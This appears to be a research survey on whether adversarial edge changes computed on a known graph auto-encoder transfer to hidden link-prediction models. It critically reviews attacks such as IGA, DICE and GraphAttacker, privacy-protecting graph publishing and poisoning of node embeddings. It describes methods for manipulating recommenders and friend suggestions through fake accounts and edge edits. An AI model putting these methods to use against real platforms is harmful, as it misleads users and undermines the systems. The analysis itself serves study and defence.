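# Transferability of White-Box Graph Adversarial Attacks to Black-Box Link-Prediction Models

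## Link prediction, hidden models and what it means for an attack to transfer

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges. Link prediction scores pairs of unconnected nodes by how likely they are to have an unrecorded edge or to form one later. Social networks use these scores to suggest contacts, and shops use them to suggest products. An attacker can raise or lower a score by adding or deleting a few well-chosen edges, and since about 2018 researchers have known how to compute these changes for a model whose parameters they all know. Companies rarely publish the parameters of their recommenders, so the practical question is whether an attack transfers, meaning that edge changes computed on a model the attacker knows also mislead one the attacker cannot inspect.

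*The Link Prediction Problem for Social Networks* (Liben-Nowell and Kleinberg, 2004) gave the task a form that is still common. An algorithm receives the edges from one period and ranks the missing pairs, and is scored on how many of its top-ranked pairs become linked in the next period. The data were coauthorships among physicists from 1994–1996, used to predict new ones in 1997–1999. Random guesses were right between 0.15% and 0.48% of the time, depending on the field. The better formulas were right 40 to 50 times as often, using only the network's structure.

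*Sparse Vicious Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (Trappolini, Maiorca and colleagues, 2022) motivates its attack with an example of friend suggestion. Sammy wants to be among the accounts that a social network recommends to Terry, an influencer. Sammy can't control whom Terry follows, but can follow and unfollow people and perhaps open some fake accounts, and all of those edits affect the score of the pair (Terry, Sammy).

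Recommending films is also a link-prediction problem. *Graph Convolutional Matrix Completion* (van den Berg, Kipf and Welling, 2017) represents users and items as nodes, draws an edge for every rating, and treats recommendation as predicting unobserved edges. The graph is bipartite, meaning that every edge joins a user to an item. A fake profile that rates twenty films adds one node and twenty edges to this graph.

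### How a predictor scores a pair

The oldest predictors are heuristics, which are fixed formulas that need no training. Lü and Zhou (2010) collect twenty of them in *Link Prediction in Complex Networks*, and six recur in the experiments on transfer. In the table, k(x) is the number of neighbours of node x (its degree), and c is the number of neighbours that x and y share. In the example, x has four neighbours and y has five, and they share two. One of the shared neighbours has 10 neighbours and the other has 100. The last column gives the score after someone deletes the edge between x and the shared neighbour with 10.

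| Predictor | Score of the pair x, y | Before | After one deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common neighbours | c | 2 | 1 |
| Jaccard | c / (k(x) + k(y) − c) | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Adamic-Adar | sum of 1 / log k(z) over shared neighbours z | 0.65 | 0.22 |
| Resource allocation | sum of 1 / k(z) over shared neighbours z | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Preferential attachment | k(x) · k(y) | 20 | 15 |
| Katz index | β·p₁ + β²·p₂ + β³·p₃ + … | 0.0050 | 0.0025 |

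In the Katz index, pₗ is the number of paths of length l between x and y, and β is a damping factor that gives long paths little weight. When β is very small, the Katz ranking is almost the same as the common-neighbours ranking. The figures use β = 0.05 and only the two-step paths.

One deleted edge cuts five of the six scores at least in half. An attacker who chose that deletion to lower the Jaccard score would also have at least halved four other scores without looking at their formulas. Preferential attachment loses only a quarter, because it ignores who the neighbours are. More generally, the 2024 review *Can GNNs Learn Link Heuristics?* classes most of the common heuristics, Katz included, as dependent on the number of common neighbours.

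The formulas need some adjustment on a user-item graph. A user's neighbours are items and an item's neighbours are users, so a user and an item never share a neighbour. The shortest informative path between them has three edges. If the items are films, for example, the path goes from the user to a film they rated, then to another user who rated it, and then to the film in question.

Other predictors use more of the graph than the two nodes' immediate neighbourhoods. Rooted PageRank starts a random walk at x, returns it to x with a fixed probability at each step, and scores y by the share of time the walk spends there. SimRank scores two nodes by how similar their neighbours are, with a damping factor at each step outward. *DeepWalk* (Perozzi, Al-Rfou and Skiena, 2014) treats short random walks as sentences and learns a vector for each node the way language models of the time learned vectors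 for words. *node2vec* (2016) adds two parameters that control how readily the walk steps back and how far it strays; *Citation Recommendation using Deep Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2025) notes that setting both to 1 gives the same walk as DeepWalk. Both methods produce node vectors, and a further step turns two vectors into a score for the pair.

A graph auto-encoder (GAE) learns its vectors with a graph neural network (GNN), which represents each node by combining information from its neighbours. The version that Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Variational Graph Auto-Encoders*, described has two layers:

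Z = Ã · ReLU(Ã · X · W₀) · W₁

The adjacency matrix A has a 1 wherever an edge joins two nodes, and also along its diagonal. Ã is the same matrix rescaled by the nodes' degrees. X holds the features of the nodes (or the identity matrix if they have none), W₀ and W₁ are the weights that training adjusts, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each multiplication by Ã mixes a node's row with the rows of its neighbours, so after two layers the vector z(x) depends on everything within two steps of x. The score is then

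score(x, y) = σ(z(x) · z(y)), where σ(a) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a)).

The inner product is large when the two vectors point the same way, and σ squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1.

Because this formula is differentiable in A, an attacker can compute the derivative of the target pair's score with respect to every entry of A. Each derivative estimates how much an existing or possible edge affects that score. This makes the GAE a natural surrogate, the known model on which an attacker computes a perturbation.

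The GAE is also a fairly conventional predictor. On Cora, a citation network, Kipf and Welling's GAE reached an AUC (the chance that a true link outscores a non-link) of 0.843 without node features, against 0.831 for DeepWalk. Node features raised the GAE's AUC to 0.910. The similar accuracy from structure alone makes it plausible that the two methods rely on the same edges, but does not prove it. There is also a theory that many link-prediction heuristics can be approximated from the small subgraph around a pair of nodes.

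### What "black-box" hides

An attacker may lack knowledge of the model, the graph, or both. *A Survey of Adversarial Learning on Graphs* (2020) represents the attacker's knowledge as a triple of the data, the model's function and the model's parameters. A white-box attacker has all three. An attacker with a surrogate has all or part of the data, and uses the surrogate's function and parameters in place of the model's.

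Authors disagree about whether to call a transfer attack gray-box or black-box. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2020) defines a gray-box attacker as one who lacks the model's parameters but has the training labels, and so can train a surrogate. Its black-box attacker has neither, but can read the graph and query the model for outputs. Jin, Li and colleagues had node classification in mind, where the labels (a paper's topic, say) are separate from the graph. In link prediction the labels are the edges, so anyone who can read the graph has training labels, and nearly every "black-box" experiment is gray-box by this definition. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (2022) would still call these experiments black-box, because its definition requires only that the attacker lack access to the parameters. Usage has not settled since.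 *Attacking Graph Foundation Models Through Their Shared Representation* (2026) reserves gray-box for edges crafted on one model and applied to another, and black-box for an attacker who reads output scores.

In the main link-prediction papers, "black-box" means that only the model is hidden from the attacker. This is true of the work by Trappolini and colleagues, of *Link Prediction Adversarial Attack* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2018), which computes perturbations on a GAE, and of *Adversarial Attacks on Link Prediction Algorithms Based on Graph Neural Networks* (Lin, Ji and Li, 2020). Lin, Ji and Li assume perfect knowledge of the graph but concede that only the most sophisticated adversaries would have it. That concession deserves weight because follower lists are often public, but purchase histories usually are not.

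 Success with the whole graph in hand is therefore closer to an upper limit on what an outsider could do.

### Before or after training, up or down

Jin and colleagues formulate evasion and poisoning as two cases of one problem. The attacker looks for a changed graph that minimises an attack loss, given a model trained on some graph G′. If G′ is the clean graph, the attack is evasion, because the model is already fixed and only its input changes. If G′ is the changed graph, the attack is poisoning, because the model learns from the attacker's edges.

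How much this matters depends on the victim, the hidden model to which the attacker's perturbation is applied. A heuristic has no training phase, so it computes its score on the new graph. A GAE can process the new adjacency matrix with its old weights, or it can be retrained. DeepWalk and node2vec learn their vectors from walks on one graph, so they ordinarily have to be retrained when the graph changes.

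Retraining alone offers little protection. In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) tested attacks on node classification against models that stayed fixed and models that were retrained on the altered graph, using the same surrogate for every victim. On Cora, with one changed edge per target, Nettack made a standard GNN misclassify 29.6% of target nodes when the model stayed fixed and 33.5% when it was retrained. The other attacks also did slightly better after retraining.

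The attacker may want to hide a link or to promote one. Chen and colleagues concentrate on hiding, which they point out has legitimate uses, such as keeping someone else's predictor from revealing a private relationship. Sammy wants to promote a link. Hiding a link from the common-neighbours score requires deleting edges, some of which may belong to other people, whereas promoting one only requires adding edges, which anyone can do from their own account on most platforms. But to be promoted in a recommender, a link must beat every other candidate for a place on a short list, while a hidden link only has to drop off it.

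### A definition of transfer

Let G be the clean graph, t the target pair, S the surrogate and V the victim. A perturbation D is a set of edges to add or delete, and the perturbation budget m is the largest number of changes the attacker may make. The attack has two steps:

1. Choose D to maximise L(S(G + D), t), with at most m changes in D.
2. Apply the same D to the victim and read off V(G + D, t).

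The loss L is computed only on the target pair t. To hide a true link, for example, L can be −log of the surrogate's score, which grows as the score falls. The first step uses no information about V. The attack transfers on t if V's prediction for t is correct on G and wrong on G + D.

Nobody solves the first step exactly, because there are too many possible perturbations to check. The smallest network in Chen and colleagues' experiments, a co-authorship graph called NS, has 1,461 nodes and so about 1.07 million node pairs. There are roughly 5 × 10⁵³ ways to choose ten of those pairs. Attackers instead pick edges greedily, usually by following the surrogate's gradient, which gives a good perturbation for S but not necessarily the best one. An attack can therefore fail to transfer because the search was weak, as well as because the models differ.

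### Three comparisons

A high failure rate on the victim after an attack does not by itself show that the attack transferred, because the victim may have done badly on the clean graph too. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the common-neighbours predictor had an accuracy of only 48% on NS and 16% on a network of yeast proteins before any attack. They attribute the low figures partly to a harder test set than the one used for the neural models. The failure rate should therefore count only pairs that the victim predicted correctly beforehand, since an attack has no effect if it hides a link that the victim had already missed.

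Any perturbation of that size might have succeeded, so a random perturbation with the same number of changes serves as a control. This control is easy to beat because most random edges in a large graph are far from the target pair. On NS, random changes defeated common neighbours for 2.3% of targets, while the GAE-based perturbation did so for 100%.

That gap overstates how much the attacker learned from the surrogate, because most of it disappears in a third comparison, with a simple rule that uses no surrogate. Chen and colleagues adapted a rule called DICE, which deletes some of the target pair's own links and connects the pair to distant nodes. It succeeded for 83% of the same kind of target. Most of the gap therefore comes from knowing where to make changes, and the rest comes from the gradient.

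Ngo and colleagues found the same pattern, but more pronounced, in node classification. Their baseline picks edges from the degrees and features of nodes, without gradients or a surrogate. On the citation network Citeseer, with one changed edge, the baseline fooled an undefended GNN for 15% of targets, while the six surrogate-based attacks fooled it for 23% to 35%. Against GNNGuard, a model with a built-in defence, the baseline reached 4.7% and none of the six did better. A surrogate may therefore help against some victim models but not others, and telling which requires a comparison with a simple baseline.

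Few transfer experiments on link prediction include all three comparisons. Lin and colleagues report each heuristic's clean performance but no random perturbation in their transfer test. Trappolini and colleagues ran their random baselines only against the white-box model.

### What the metrics can hide

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of target pairs whose prediction the attack flips within the budget. Whether a prediction flips depends on the score threshold, which varies between papers. Chen and colleagues count a GAE score above 0.5 as a predicted link, while Trappolini and colleagues use 0.6. A recommender that shows a ranked list may have no threshold, and a pair can score above 0.5 and still rank below hundreds of other candidates.

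ASR also doesn't show how many changes an attack was allowed to make. Chen and colleagues allow as many changes as there are edges touching the target pair, which averages about 190 on their Facebook network. A 100% success rate there isn't equivalent to one achieved with a limit of three changes. ASR also depends on which targets are chosen. Ngo and colleagues criticise the usual practice of choosing target nodes by classification confidence plus a random sample, because it can leave out nodes with many neighbours, which are harder to attack. In their experiments, such choices were enough to completely distort the comparison between attacks.

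AUC needs no threshold. To estimate it, one draws a true link and a non-link at random n times and compares the scores. If the true link wins n₁ times and ties n₂ times,

AUC = (n₁ + 0.5·n₂) / n.

Lü and Zhou give a small example with two held-out links and three non-links, which makes six comparisons. The held-out link scores higher in three and ties in two. Each tie counts as half, so the AUC is (3 + 2 × 0.5)/6, or about 0.67, compared with 0.5 for random scoring.

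AUC averages over the whole ranking, but users see only the top. NS has about 430 non-links for every link. With an AUC of 0.99, a true link still ranks below 1% of the non-links on average, or more than 10,000 pairs. In Lü and Zhou's survey, a random-walk score on the US power grid had an AUC of 0.953, yet only 8% of its top-ranked predictions were correct.

An attack on a single pair would barely change the AUC over the whole graph, so Lin and colleagues compute it over the targets alone, by default ten links and ten non-links. The attacker tries to lower the links' scores and raise the non-links' scores, so the AUC can fall far below 0.5, which means that non-links outscore links in most comparisons. This AUC does not measure the effect on the model's other predictions. Each run also compares only 100 link/non-link pairings, so small differences between victim models should not carry much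 weight.

The hit ratio, HR@K, is the share of users who see at least one promoted item among their top K recommendations, which makes it the metric closest to what a user of a recommender experiences. Its weakness is the sharp cut-off. If an attacker lifts a film from 9,000th place to 11th for every user, HR@10 does not change, although one more fake profile might bring the film into the top 10. If the film starts in 11th place, a small rise is enough to make the same attack look very effective. HR@K also rises with the number of items the attacker promotes, since one hit per user is enough, and it does not distinguish a film in first place from one in Kth place.

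## An attack computed on a graph auto-encoder and tried on other predictors

Chen and colleagues, who believed they were the first to attack link prediction, also tested transfer in their 2018 paper. They computed edge changes on a graph auto-encoder (GAE) with a method they called the iterative gradient attack (IGA), then gave the altered graphs to seven other predictors. The attack misled those predictors more often than it misled the GAE, even though it used the GAE's own parameters. Chen and colleagues concluded that the GAE was the most robust of the eight predictors, but their baselines suggest another explanation for much of the gap.

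### How IGA picks edges

The attacker trains a GAE once on the clean graph and then keeps its weights fixed. The attack loss is the cross-entropy on a single target pair (u, v):

L = −w · Y · ln(s) − (1 − Y) · ln(1 − s)

Here s is the GAE's score for the pair, Y is 1 if the link exists and 0 if it does not, and w is the ratio of non-links to links in the graph. Training adjusts the GAE's weights to lower the sum of this loss over all pairs, and w keeps the many non-links from dominating the sum. The attack instead changes the graph to raise the loss on one pair.

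If the target is a true link, the second term vanishes and the chain rule gives

∂L/∂A(i, j) = −w · (1 − s) · ∂(z(u) · z(v)) / ∂A(i, j).

The factor w · (1 − s) is the same for every entry of the adjacency matrix A, so the ranking of edges depends only on how strongly each one changes the inner product of the two node vectors. An attacker can hurt the prediction by deleting existing edges that raise the inner product, which have negative derivatives, or by adding missing edges that would lower it, which have positive derivatives. Because the GAE has two layers, an edge can have a non-zero derivative only if at least one of its ends lies within two steps of u or v.

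The attack then repeats four steps:

1. Compute the derivative of L with respect to every entry of A.
2. Average the derivatives for (i, j) and (j, i). The GAE treats these entries as separate numbers, but in an undirected graph they are the same edge.
3. Go through the entries from the largest absolute value down and take the first feasible one. A positive derivative calls for adding an edge, so it is feasible only where no edge exists. A negative derivative calls for deleting one, so it needs an existing edge.
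4. Flip that edge and return to step 1 with the new graph.

The loop stops after k rounds, where k is the degree of the target link (the number of other edges that touch u or v). If u has four other neighbours and v has five, the attacker may make nine changes.

Recomputing the gradient is slow but makes the attack succeed more often. A derivative describes the effect of a tiny change, whereas a flip moves an entry from 0 to 1, and each flip alters the effect of the next. When Chen and colleagues computed the gradient once and flipped the top k edges together, they fooled the GAE for 25% of targets on the co-authorship network NS, 37% on the yeast protein network and 15% on Facebook. Full IGA, which recomputes the gradient, fooled it for 56%, 70% and 53%.

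The experiments used two versions of IGA. The unlimited version may change any edge in the graph, which suits a data publisher who wants to hide a link before releasing the data. The single-node version may change only edges at one end of the target pair, which is closer to Sammy's position in the friend-suggestion example. Trappolini and colleagues later adapted IGA as a comparison for their own attack, which uses fake accounts.

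Both versions need the gradient over the whole adjacency matrix, and Chen and colleagues name memory as the main obstacle to attacking larger graphs. Their largest network had 4,039 nodes. The matrix for a network of a million nodes would have 10¹² entries, or about four terabytes at four bytes per entry.

### Results on the hidden predictors

The victims included two embedding methods, DeepWalk and node2vec, and five similarity indices: common neighbours, resource allocation, the Katz index and two versions of local random walk. Local random walk scores a pair of nodes by the chance that a walk of three or five steps from one ends at the other.

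The table compares the ASR of unlimited IGA with that of DICE, the rule that edits the target pair's own links without a surrogate. DICE had the same budget as IGA and used the first half to delete links and the second half to add links to distant nodes.

| Victim | NS: IGA | NS: DICE | Yeast: IGA | Yeast: DICE | Facebook: IGA | Facebook: DICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAE (the surrogate) | 56.2% | 1.8% | 69.5% | 2.0% | 52.8% | 0.3% |
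| DeepWalk | 76.8% | 49.8% | 96.2% | 76.7% | 100% | 100% |
| node2vec | 71.4% | 44.4% | 96.2% | 76.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Common neighbours | 100% | 83.3% | 100% | 97.7% | 100% | 98.9% |
| Resource allocation | 95.7% | 92.0% | 98.6% | 97.7% | 100% | 90.8% |
| Katz | 100% | 83.3% | 100% | 97.9% | 100% | 81.3% |
| Local random walk, 3 steps | 100% | 92.4% | 100% | 96.7% | 100% | 93.2% |
| Local random walk, 5 steps | 100% | 95.0% | 100% | 95.7% | 100% | 94.4% |

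Random changes rarely worked. Their highest ASR was 11%, against local random walk on Facebook, and they never fooled the GAE.

Restricting the attacker to one end of the pair weakened the attack against the surrogate but strengthened it against some victims. Against the GAE, the ASR fell by more than half on all three graphs, to 24%, 32% and 23%. On NS, however, it rose from 77% to 100% against DeepWalk and from 71% to 96% against node2vec. Chen and colleagues suggest that the restriction concentrates the changes on one node, whose neighbourhood then changes more. Averaged over the eight predictors, the single-node attack outperformed the unlimited one only on NS, though they describe it as the better of the two. The NS figures show that the edges that best fool the surrogate aren't always the ones that best fool the victim.

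### Why the known model was the hardest to fool

In 2018, Chen and colleagues' attack did not work best on the GAE, even though it was computed for that model. They took this unexpected result as evidence that the GAE is robust. Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Meta-Learning-based Poisoning Attacks for Graph Link Prediction*, still cite it as an example of modern deep models being more resilient than earlier ones. But they then poisoned the training graph of a variational GAE, a closely related model that learns a probability distribution for each node's vector, and report that its link prediction became significantly worse.

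The DICE results are a reason to doubt that IGA's success on the similarity indices shows much about transfer. DICE, a rule that uses no surrogate, fooled the indices for 81% to 99% of targets but fooled the GAE for at most 2%. If such a rule does nearly as well against the indices as IGA's gradient, most of IGA's success there must come from the weakness of the indices.

Part of that weakness comes from the budget. Each shared neighbour of u and v accounts for two of the k edges around the target link, one on each side, and deleting either edge removes that neighbour from the count. An attacker can therefore bring both the common-neighbours and resource-allocation scores to zero with at most k/2 deletions, half of what the rules allow. The Katz index also falls close to zero, because Chen and colleagues set its damping factor to 0.01, which gives longer paths almost no weight. Any attack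 that finds the shared neighbours will succeed, so the budget guarantees a success rate close to 100%.

DICE can lower the common-neighbours score without targeting shared neighbours. If it deletes a random half of the edges around the pair, a shared neighbour remains only when both of its edges to the pair remain, which happens about a quarter of the time. The score therefore drops by about three quarters on average before DICE adds any edges.

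The GAE reacts differently because, with a threshold of 0.5, it predicts a link exactly when the inner product z(u) · z(v) is positive. If z(u) = (2, 1) and z(v) = (1, 2), the inner product is 4 and the score is 0.98. Halving both vectors cuts the inner product to 1, but the score is still 0.73 and the GAE still predicts the link. To flip the prediction, the attacker has to turn the vectors until the angle between them exceeds 90 degrees. Deleting random neighbours should mostly shrink the vectors and add some noise to their direction, which would explain why DICE barely affects the GAE.

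The training loss makes the GAE's threshold more lenient still. For a pair whose true chance of being linked is p, the score that minimises the weighted loss is

s = w·p / (w·p + 1 − p),

and this exceeds 0.5 as soon as p is above 1/(1 + w). On NS, w is about 430, so a well-trained GAE should predict a link for any pair with more than about a 0.23% chance of having one. A target has to fall a long way before the GAE stops predicting it.

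Chen and colleagues tested the indices more strictly, on all pairs without an observed link, but tested the neural methods on only a small part of those pairs. On NS, common neighbours and the GAE both had an AUC of 0.996 before the attack, so they ranked links about equally well, yet the GAE's accuracy was about twice as high. On Facebook, their AUCs were again nearly equal, at 0.993 and 0.992, but common neighbours had an accuracy of 31% and the GAE nearly 100%. Such a difference is hard to explain unless the two methods were held to different standards. If an index predicts a link only when it ranks near the top of a million or more pairs, even a modest drop in the link's score can push it below the cut-off. That may be why IGA needed only three or four changes on average to defeat local random walk on the yeast network, where the average target link has 59 edges around it.

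The targets may also have differed between victims, since each victim predicted a different set of links correctly before the attack. The random baseline hints at this. Chen and colleagues count a failed attack at its full budget, and random attacks almost always fail, so the average number of changes in the random runs is close to the average budget. That number was 71 for the GAE's targets and 142 for those of common neighbours on the yeast network, and 199 and 291 on Facebook. The difference is as expected, because common neighbours picks out pairs in dense parts of the graph, where the budget is larger. The extra budget probably did not decide the outcome, though, because IGA needed an average of only 26 changes against common neighbours on yeast and 50 on Facebook.

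The experiment judges the GAE by a lenient threshold and the indices by what looks like a strict one, and its attack budget is large enough to remove all the evidence the indices use. It therefore does not establish that the GAE is inherently more robust than the indices. A fairer test would have every predictor rank the same candidates and measure how far each target falls.

The gradient did help. IGA defeated common neighbours on NS with an average of 4.2 changes, against 8.2 for DICE, and three-step local random walk on Facebook with 16, against 61. On the embedding methods, it led DICE by 19 to 27 percentage points on the two smaller graphs. These results are the best signs in the paper that knowledge taken from the GAE carries over to other models. However, the advantage depended on recomputing the gradient. On NS, the version that computed it only once fooled DeepWalk for 29% of targets,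 a lower rate than DICE achieved.

On Facebook, the advantage against the embedding methods disappeared because both attacks reached 100%, and DICE needed slightly fewer changes to defeat DeepWalk (93 against 99). Chen and colleagues think that a new link to a distant node redirects many random walks in a large network. Retraining may also matter, since the embedding methods usually need it after an attack and the GAE does not.

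All of these figures may come from small samples. Chen and colleagues do not report the number of targets for each victim, but the 11.11% for random changes on Facebook is consistent with one success in nine targets.

### A different search on the same surrogate

If IGA's greedy search were weak, that could also explain why the GAE resisted the attack. *GraphAttacker* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) replaces the search with a method based on a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network learns to produce examples that another can't tell from real ones. GraphAttacker has three networks. A generator proposes a new version of the subgraph around the target, a similarity discriminator tries to distinguish it from the original, and an attack discriminator checks whether it misleads the target model. The generator learns from both discriminators.

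For link prediction, GraphAttacker again used a GAE as the target model, and its attacks were then tested on DeepWalk and node2vec as black-box models. The next table gives results for the version of GraphAttacker whose only constraint is a limit on the number of changes.

| Graph | GAE | DeepWalk | node2vec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 65.0% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| NS | 56.3% | 96.5% | 93.8% |
| Yeast | 68.7% | 94.6% | 96.8% |
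| Facebook | 57.0% | 97.5% | 95.9% |

On the three graphs that both papers used, GraphAttacker's success against the GAE is within about four percentage points of IGA's in 2018. The two search methods are quite different, so their similar results suggest that the GAE and its threshold limit how well an attack can do. Similarly, Chen, Zhang and colleagues believe that the decision boundary is harder to cross in link prediction than in node classification, because a successful attack usually has to change the predicted probability a great deal. They also found that editing only the edges attached to the pair's two nodes usually worked less well than editing the wider neighbourhood, and suspect that such edits can't easily mask the influence of other nearby links.

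As before, DICE fooled the GAE for few targets (1% to 5%) but DeepWalk for many more (50% on NS and 95% on Facebook). On the largest and densest graph, the surrogate-based attack's lead over a simple rule again shrank, to about two percentage points for DeepWalk and six for node2vec.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues conclude that GraphAttacker transfers better than IGA. The widest gap is for node2vec on NS, at 94% against 71%. However, the comparison favours GraphAttacker in two ways. Its budget was 5% of all edges, or about 123 changes on NS. The IGA figures on NS match those from 2018, when the budget averaged about ten. GraphAttacker also generates 20 altered graphs per target and counts the attack as a success if any of them works. An attacker who can't see the victim's output would not know which of the 20 to use, so if the same rule applied in the transfer test, the results overstate what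 such an attacker could achieve.

A more restricted version of GraphAttacker had to preserve the distribution of node degrees and the average similarity between the target's nodes and their neighbours. On NS, these constraints cut its success rate against the GAE to 40%, below IGA's 56%, but it fooled DeepWalk for 86% of targets and node2vec for 87%, more than IGA did. It made about four changes on average against each, while IGA made about six against DeepWalk and three against node2vec. The two papers may not count failed attacks in the same way, though. As with single-node IGA, the attack that did worse on the surrogate did better on the hidden models, so an attacker can't safely pick the most transferable perturbation by checking which one fools the surrogate most often.

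### Publishing a graph without revealing private links

A perturbation can also protect users' privacy. Suppose a social network wants to release its friendship graph to researchers, but some users have hidden certain friendships. Even if the social network removes those links, anyone can run a link predictor on the remaining graph to infer them. The social network can alter the graph to mislead such predictors, but it does not know which one an outsider will use. The alterations therefore need to transfer from the social network's surrogate model to the outsider's model, which is the victim.

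Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-based Privacy-Preserving Graph Publishing Against Sensitive Link Inference Attacks*, treat the entries of the published adjacency matrix A′ as numbers between 0 and 1 that training can adjust. Their surrogate is a GNN that turns nodes into vectors, followed by a prediction head, the part that turns two vectors into a score. Each round has two stages. First they train a new surrogate from scratch to tell links from non-links in the current version of the graph. Then they take one gradient step on the graph to reduce

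L = average of −ln(1 − s) over the private links + α · ‖A − A′‖²,

where s is the surrogate's score for a private link. The first term pushes these scores towards zero. The second penalises differences from the original graph, and α sets the balance. At the end, they draw each edge at random with the probability that the learned matrix gives it.

IGA trains its GAE once, so its changes only have to fool one fixed set of weights, whereas here the graph has to fool a series of newly trained surrogates. Wu and colleagues argue that a surrogate not retrained from scratch would retain what it had learned about the private links from earlier versions of the graph, and so stop resembling a real attacker. In practice they retrain it every 50 steps, which gave much the same results as retraining at every step.

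They masked 10% of the links in each of six graphs as private and tried eight ways of inferring them. Three were the common-neighbours, Adamic-Adar and resource-allocation formulas. A fourth was SEAL, which trains a model on the subgraphs around pairs. The other four used node2vec or GAE vectors, either with cosine similarity (which compares the directions of two vectors) or with a trained classifier. Altering the Cora graph reduced the AUC of most of these attacks to about 0.5, no better than guessing. A predictor trained on the altered graph still predicted ordinary held-out links with an AUC of 0.81, so the graph retained useful information about its other links.

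Wu and colleagues also tested mismatched surrogates directly, using three prediction heads: cosine similarity, the inner product and a small neural network. The publisher trained against one head, and the attacker could use any of the three. A mismatch led to "only slight performance degradation" in the protection. This is weak evidence of transfer in general, since the test covered only Cora and changed only the last stage of the model. The eight inference attacks are a harder test. Among them, node2vec provides stronger evidence than the three formulas, which are easy to mislead, and it does not use a GNN.

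The publisher also has far more freedom than IGA's attacker, because it can edit anyone's links and has no fixed limit of a few edges per target. A version that could only delete edges had a lower maximum protection than one that could also add them, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the smaller overall change. Limiting the candidates to existing edges and an equal number of sampled non-links also eases the memory problem that limited IGA. With these settings, they processed a simulated graph of 100,000 nodes in 9.2 minutes, using 6.2 GB of memory on average.

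Wu and colleagues claim more than an empirical result. They give a lower bound on the error of any attacker, whatever model the attacker uses:

P(error) ≥ (H(E) − I(G′; E) − 1) / log N

E is the set of private links, H(E) is the uncertainty about it, I(G′; E) is the information that the published graph G′ carries about it, and N is the number of possible sets E. Every attacker must fail more often when the graph reveals less. If training reliably reduced I(G′; E), the protection would carry over to any victim model, including future ones.

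There are two problems with relying on this. First, "error" in the formula means failing to recover the whole set exactly, so an attacker who finds 99 of 100 private friendships still counts as having failed. Second, the proof that training reduces I(G′; E) assumes that each retrained surrogate extracts the maximum information from the graph, and that this maximum stays the same as the graph changes. A real GNN may miss patterns that another model would find. Wu and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that a GNN surrogate may not represent every adversary.

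### Changing the strength of links

In many networks a link has a weight, such as the number of messages between two users. *IGA-LWP* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) adapts IGA to models that predict these weights. The attacker raises or lowers the weights of some existing links, without adding or deleting any, so that the model misjudges the weight of a target link. The surrogate is a graph auto-encoder with an attention mechanism, which learns how much each neighbour should count.

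The procedure follows IGA closely. The loss is the squared difference between the true and predicted weight of the target link. At each step the attacker finds the existing link with the largest derivative, then raises its weight if the derivative is positive or lowers it if negative. The budget is half the degree of the target link. Pu and colleagues ran ten trials with ten target links each on four small networks, the largest of which connects 1,899 students who exchanged messages online.

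On the surrogate, the attack had a large effect even when it could change only the links at one end of the target link. In a network of worm neurons, the root mean squared error of the predicted weights, which were rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, rose from 0.190 to 0.301. Changing random links at the same end raised it only to 0.195. On the student network, the correlation between predicted and true weights fell from 0.52 to −0.12, so links predicted to be stronger tended to be slightly weaker.

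Pu and colleagues then gave the altered networks to DeepWalk, node2vec and a graph convolutional network (GCN), a standard type of GNN. Their attack produced the highest error for all three models on all four networks. Random changes and a rule that altered links between nodes with many shared neighbours both did much less damage.

This comparison isolates the gradient's effect better than the one with random edges in the 2018 experiments. All three attacks changed links next to the target, so knowing where to make changes can't explain the difference. The surrogate helped choose which links to change and, above all, whether to strengthen or weaken each one. Those choices evidently remained effective against models that work quite differently.

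An attacker may not need a surrogate to make this change, however. To make a strong friendship look weak, an attacker could weaken every link around it, much as DICE deletes links without using a model. Neither baseline pushed the weights in a consistent direction like this, so the experiment can't show how much of the transferred damage required the gradient.

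## Poisoned node embeddings and victims that retrain

IGA computes its edge changes on a GAE whose weights stay fixed. DeepWalk and node2vec then learn new vectors from the altered graph, so an attacker who wants to target them directly has to predict what they will learn. This makes poisoning a problem with two levels:

- Outer level: choose an altered graph A′, with at most f flipped edges, that maximises the attack loss L(A′, Z*).
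- Inner level: Z* is the set of node vectors that training produces on A′.

Every choice at the outer level changes the training problem at the inner level. The version of Cora in the first experiments below has 2,810 nodes and about 3.9 million node pairs. If training took one minute, testing each flip separately would take seven and a half years. The attacker can't simply follow a gradient either, because DeepWalk samples random walks, and sampling is not differentiable. *Adversarial Attack Framework on Graph Embedding Models with Limited Knowledge* (Chang, Rong and colleagues, 2021) avoids these problems by confining its theory to evasion, where the victim never retrains and its parameters can be treated as constants.

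Two early papers avoided the inner level by using a theorem that replaces DeepWalk's random walks with a matrix. They are *Data Poisoning attack against Unsupervised Node Embedding Methods* (Sun, Tang and colleagues, 2018) and *Adversarial Attacks on Node Embeddings via Graph Poisoning* (Bojchevski and Günnemann, 2019).

### Random walks as a matrix

The theorem comes from Qiu, Dong and colleagues (2017), in *Network Embedding as Matrix Factorization*. DeepWalk counts how often two nodes appear within T steps of each other on its walks, then learns vectors whose inner products reflect those counts. As the walks get longer, the counts settle at values that the graph alone determines. DeepWalk's training then amounts to factorising the logarithm of the matrix

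M(x, y) = vol(G) / (T · b) · [P(x, y) + P²(x, y) + … + Pᵀ(x, y)] / k(y).

Here Pʳ(x, y) is the probability that a random walk from x is at y after r steps, T in the last exponent is the window size, k(y) is the degree of y, and vol(G) is the sum of all degrees. b is the number of random nodes that training contrasts with each real pair. An entry is large if two nodes appear together on walks more often than expected from their degrees alone.

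The two-step term, P²(x, y)/k(y), equals the pair's resource-allocation score divided by k(x) · k(y). In the unlinked pair from the table of heuristics, x has four neighbours and y has five, and they share two, with degrees 10 and 100. The pair's two-step term is 0.11/20, or 0.0055. Deleting the edge between x and the shared neighbour with degree 10 reduces it to 0.01/15, or about 0.0007. An edge deletion that hurts the resource-allocation heuristic therefore also removes most of this part of DeepWalk's evidence.

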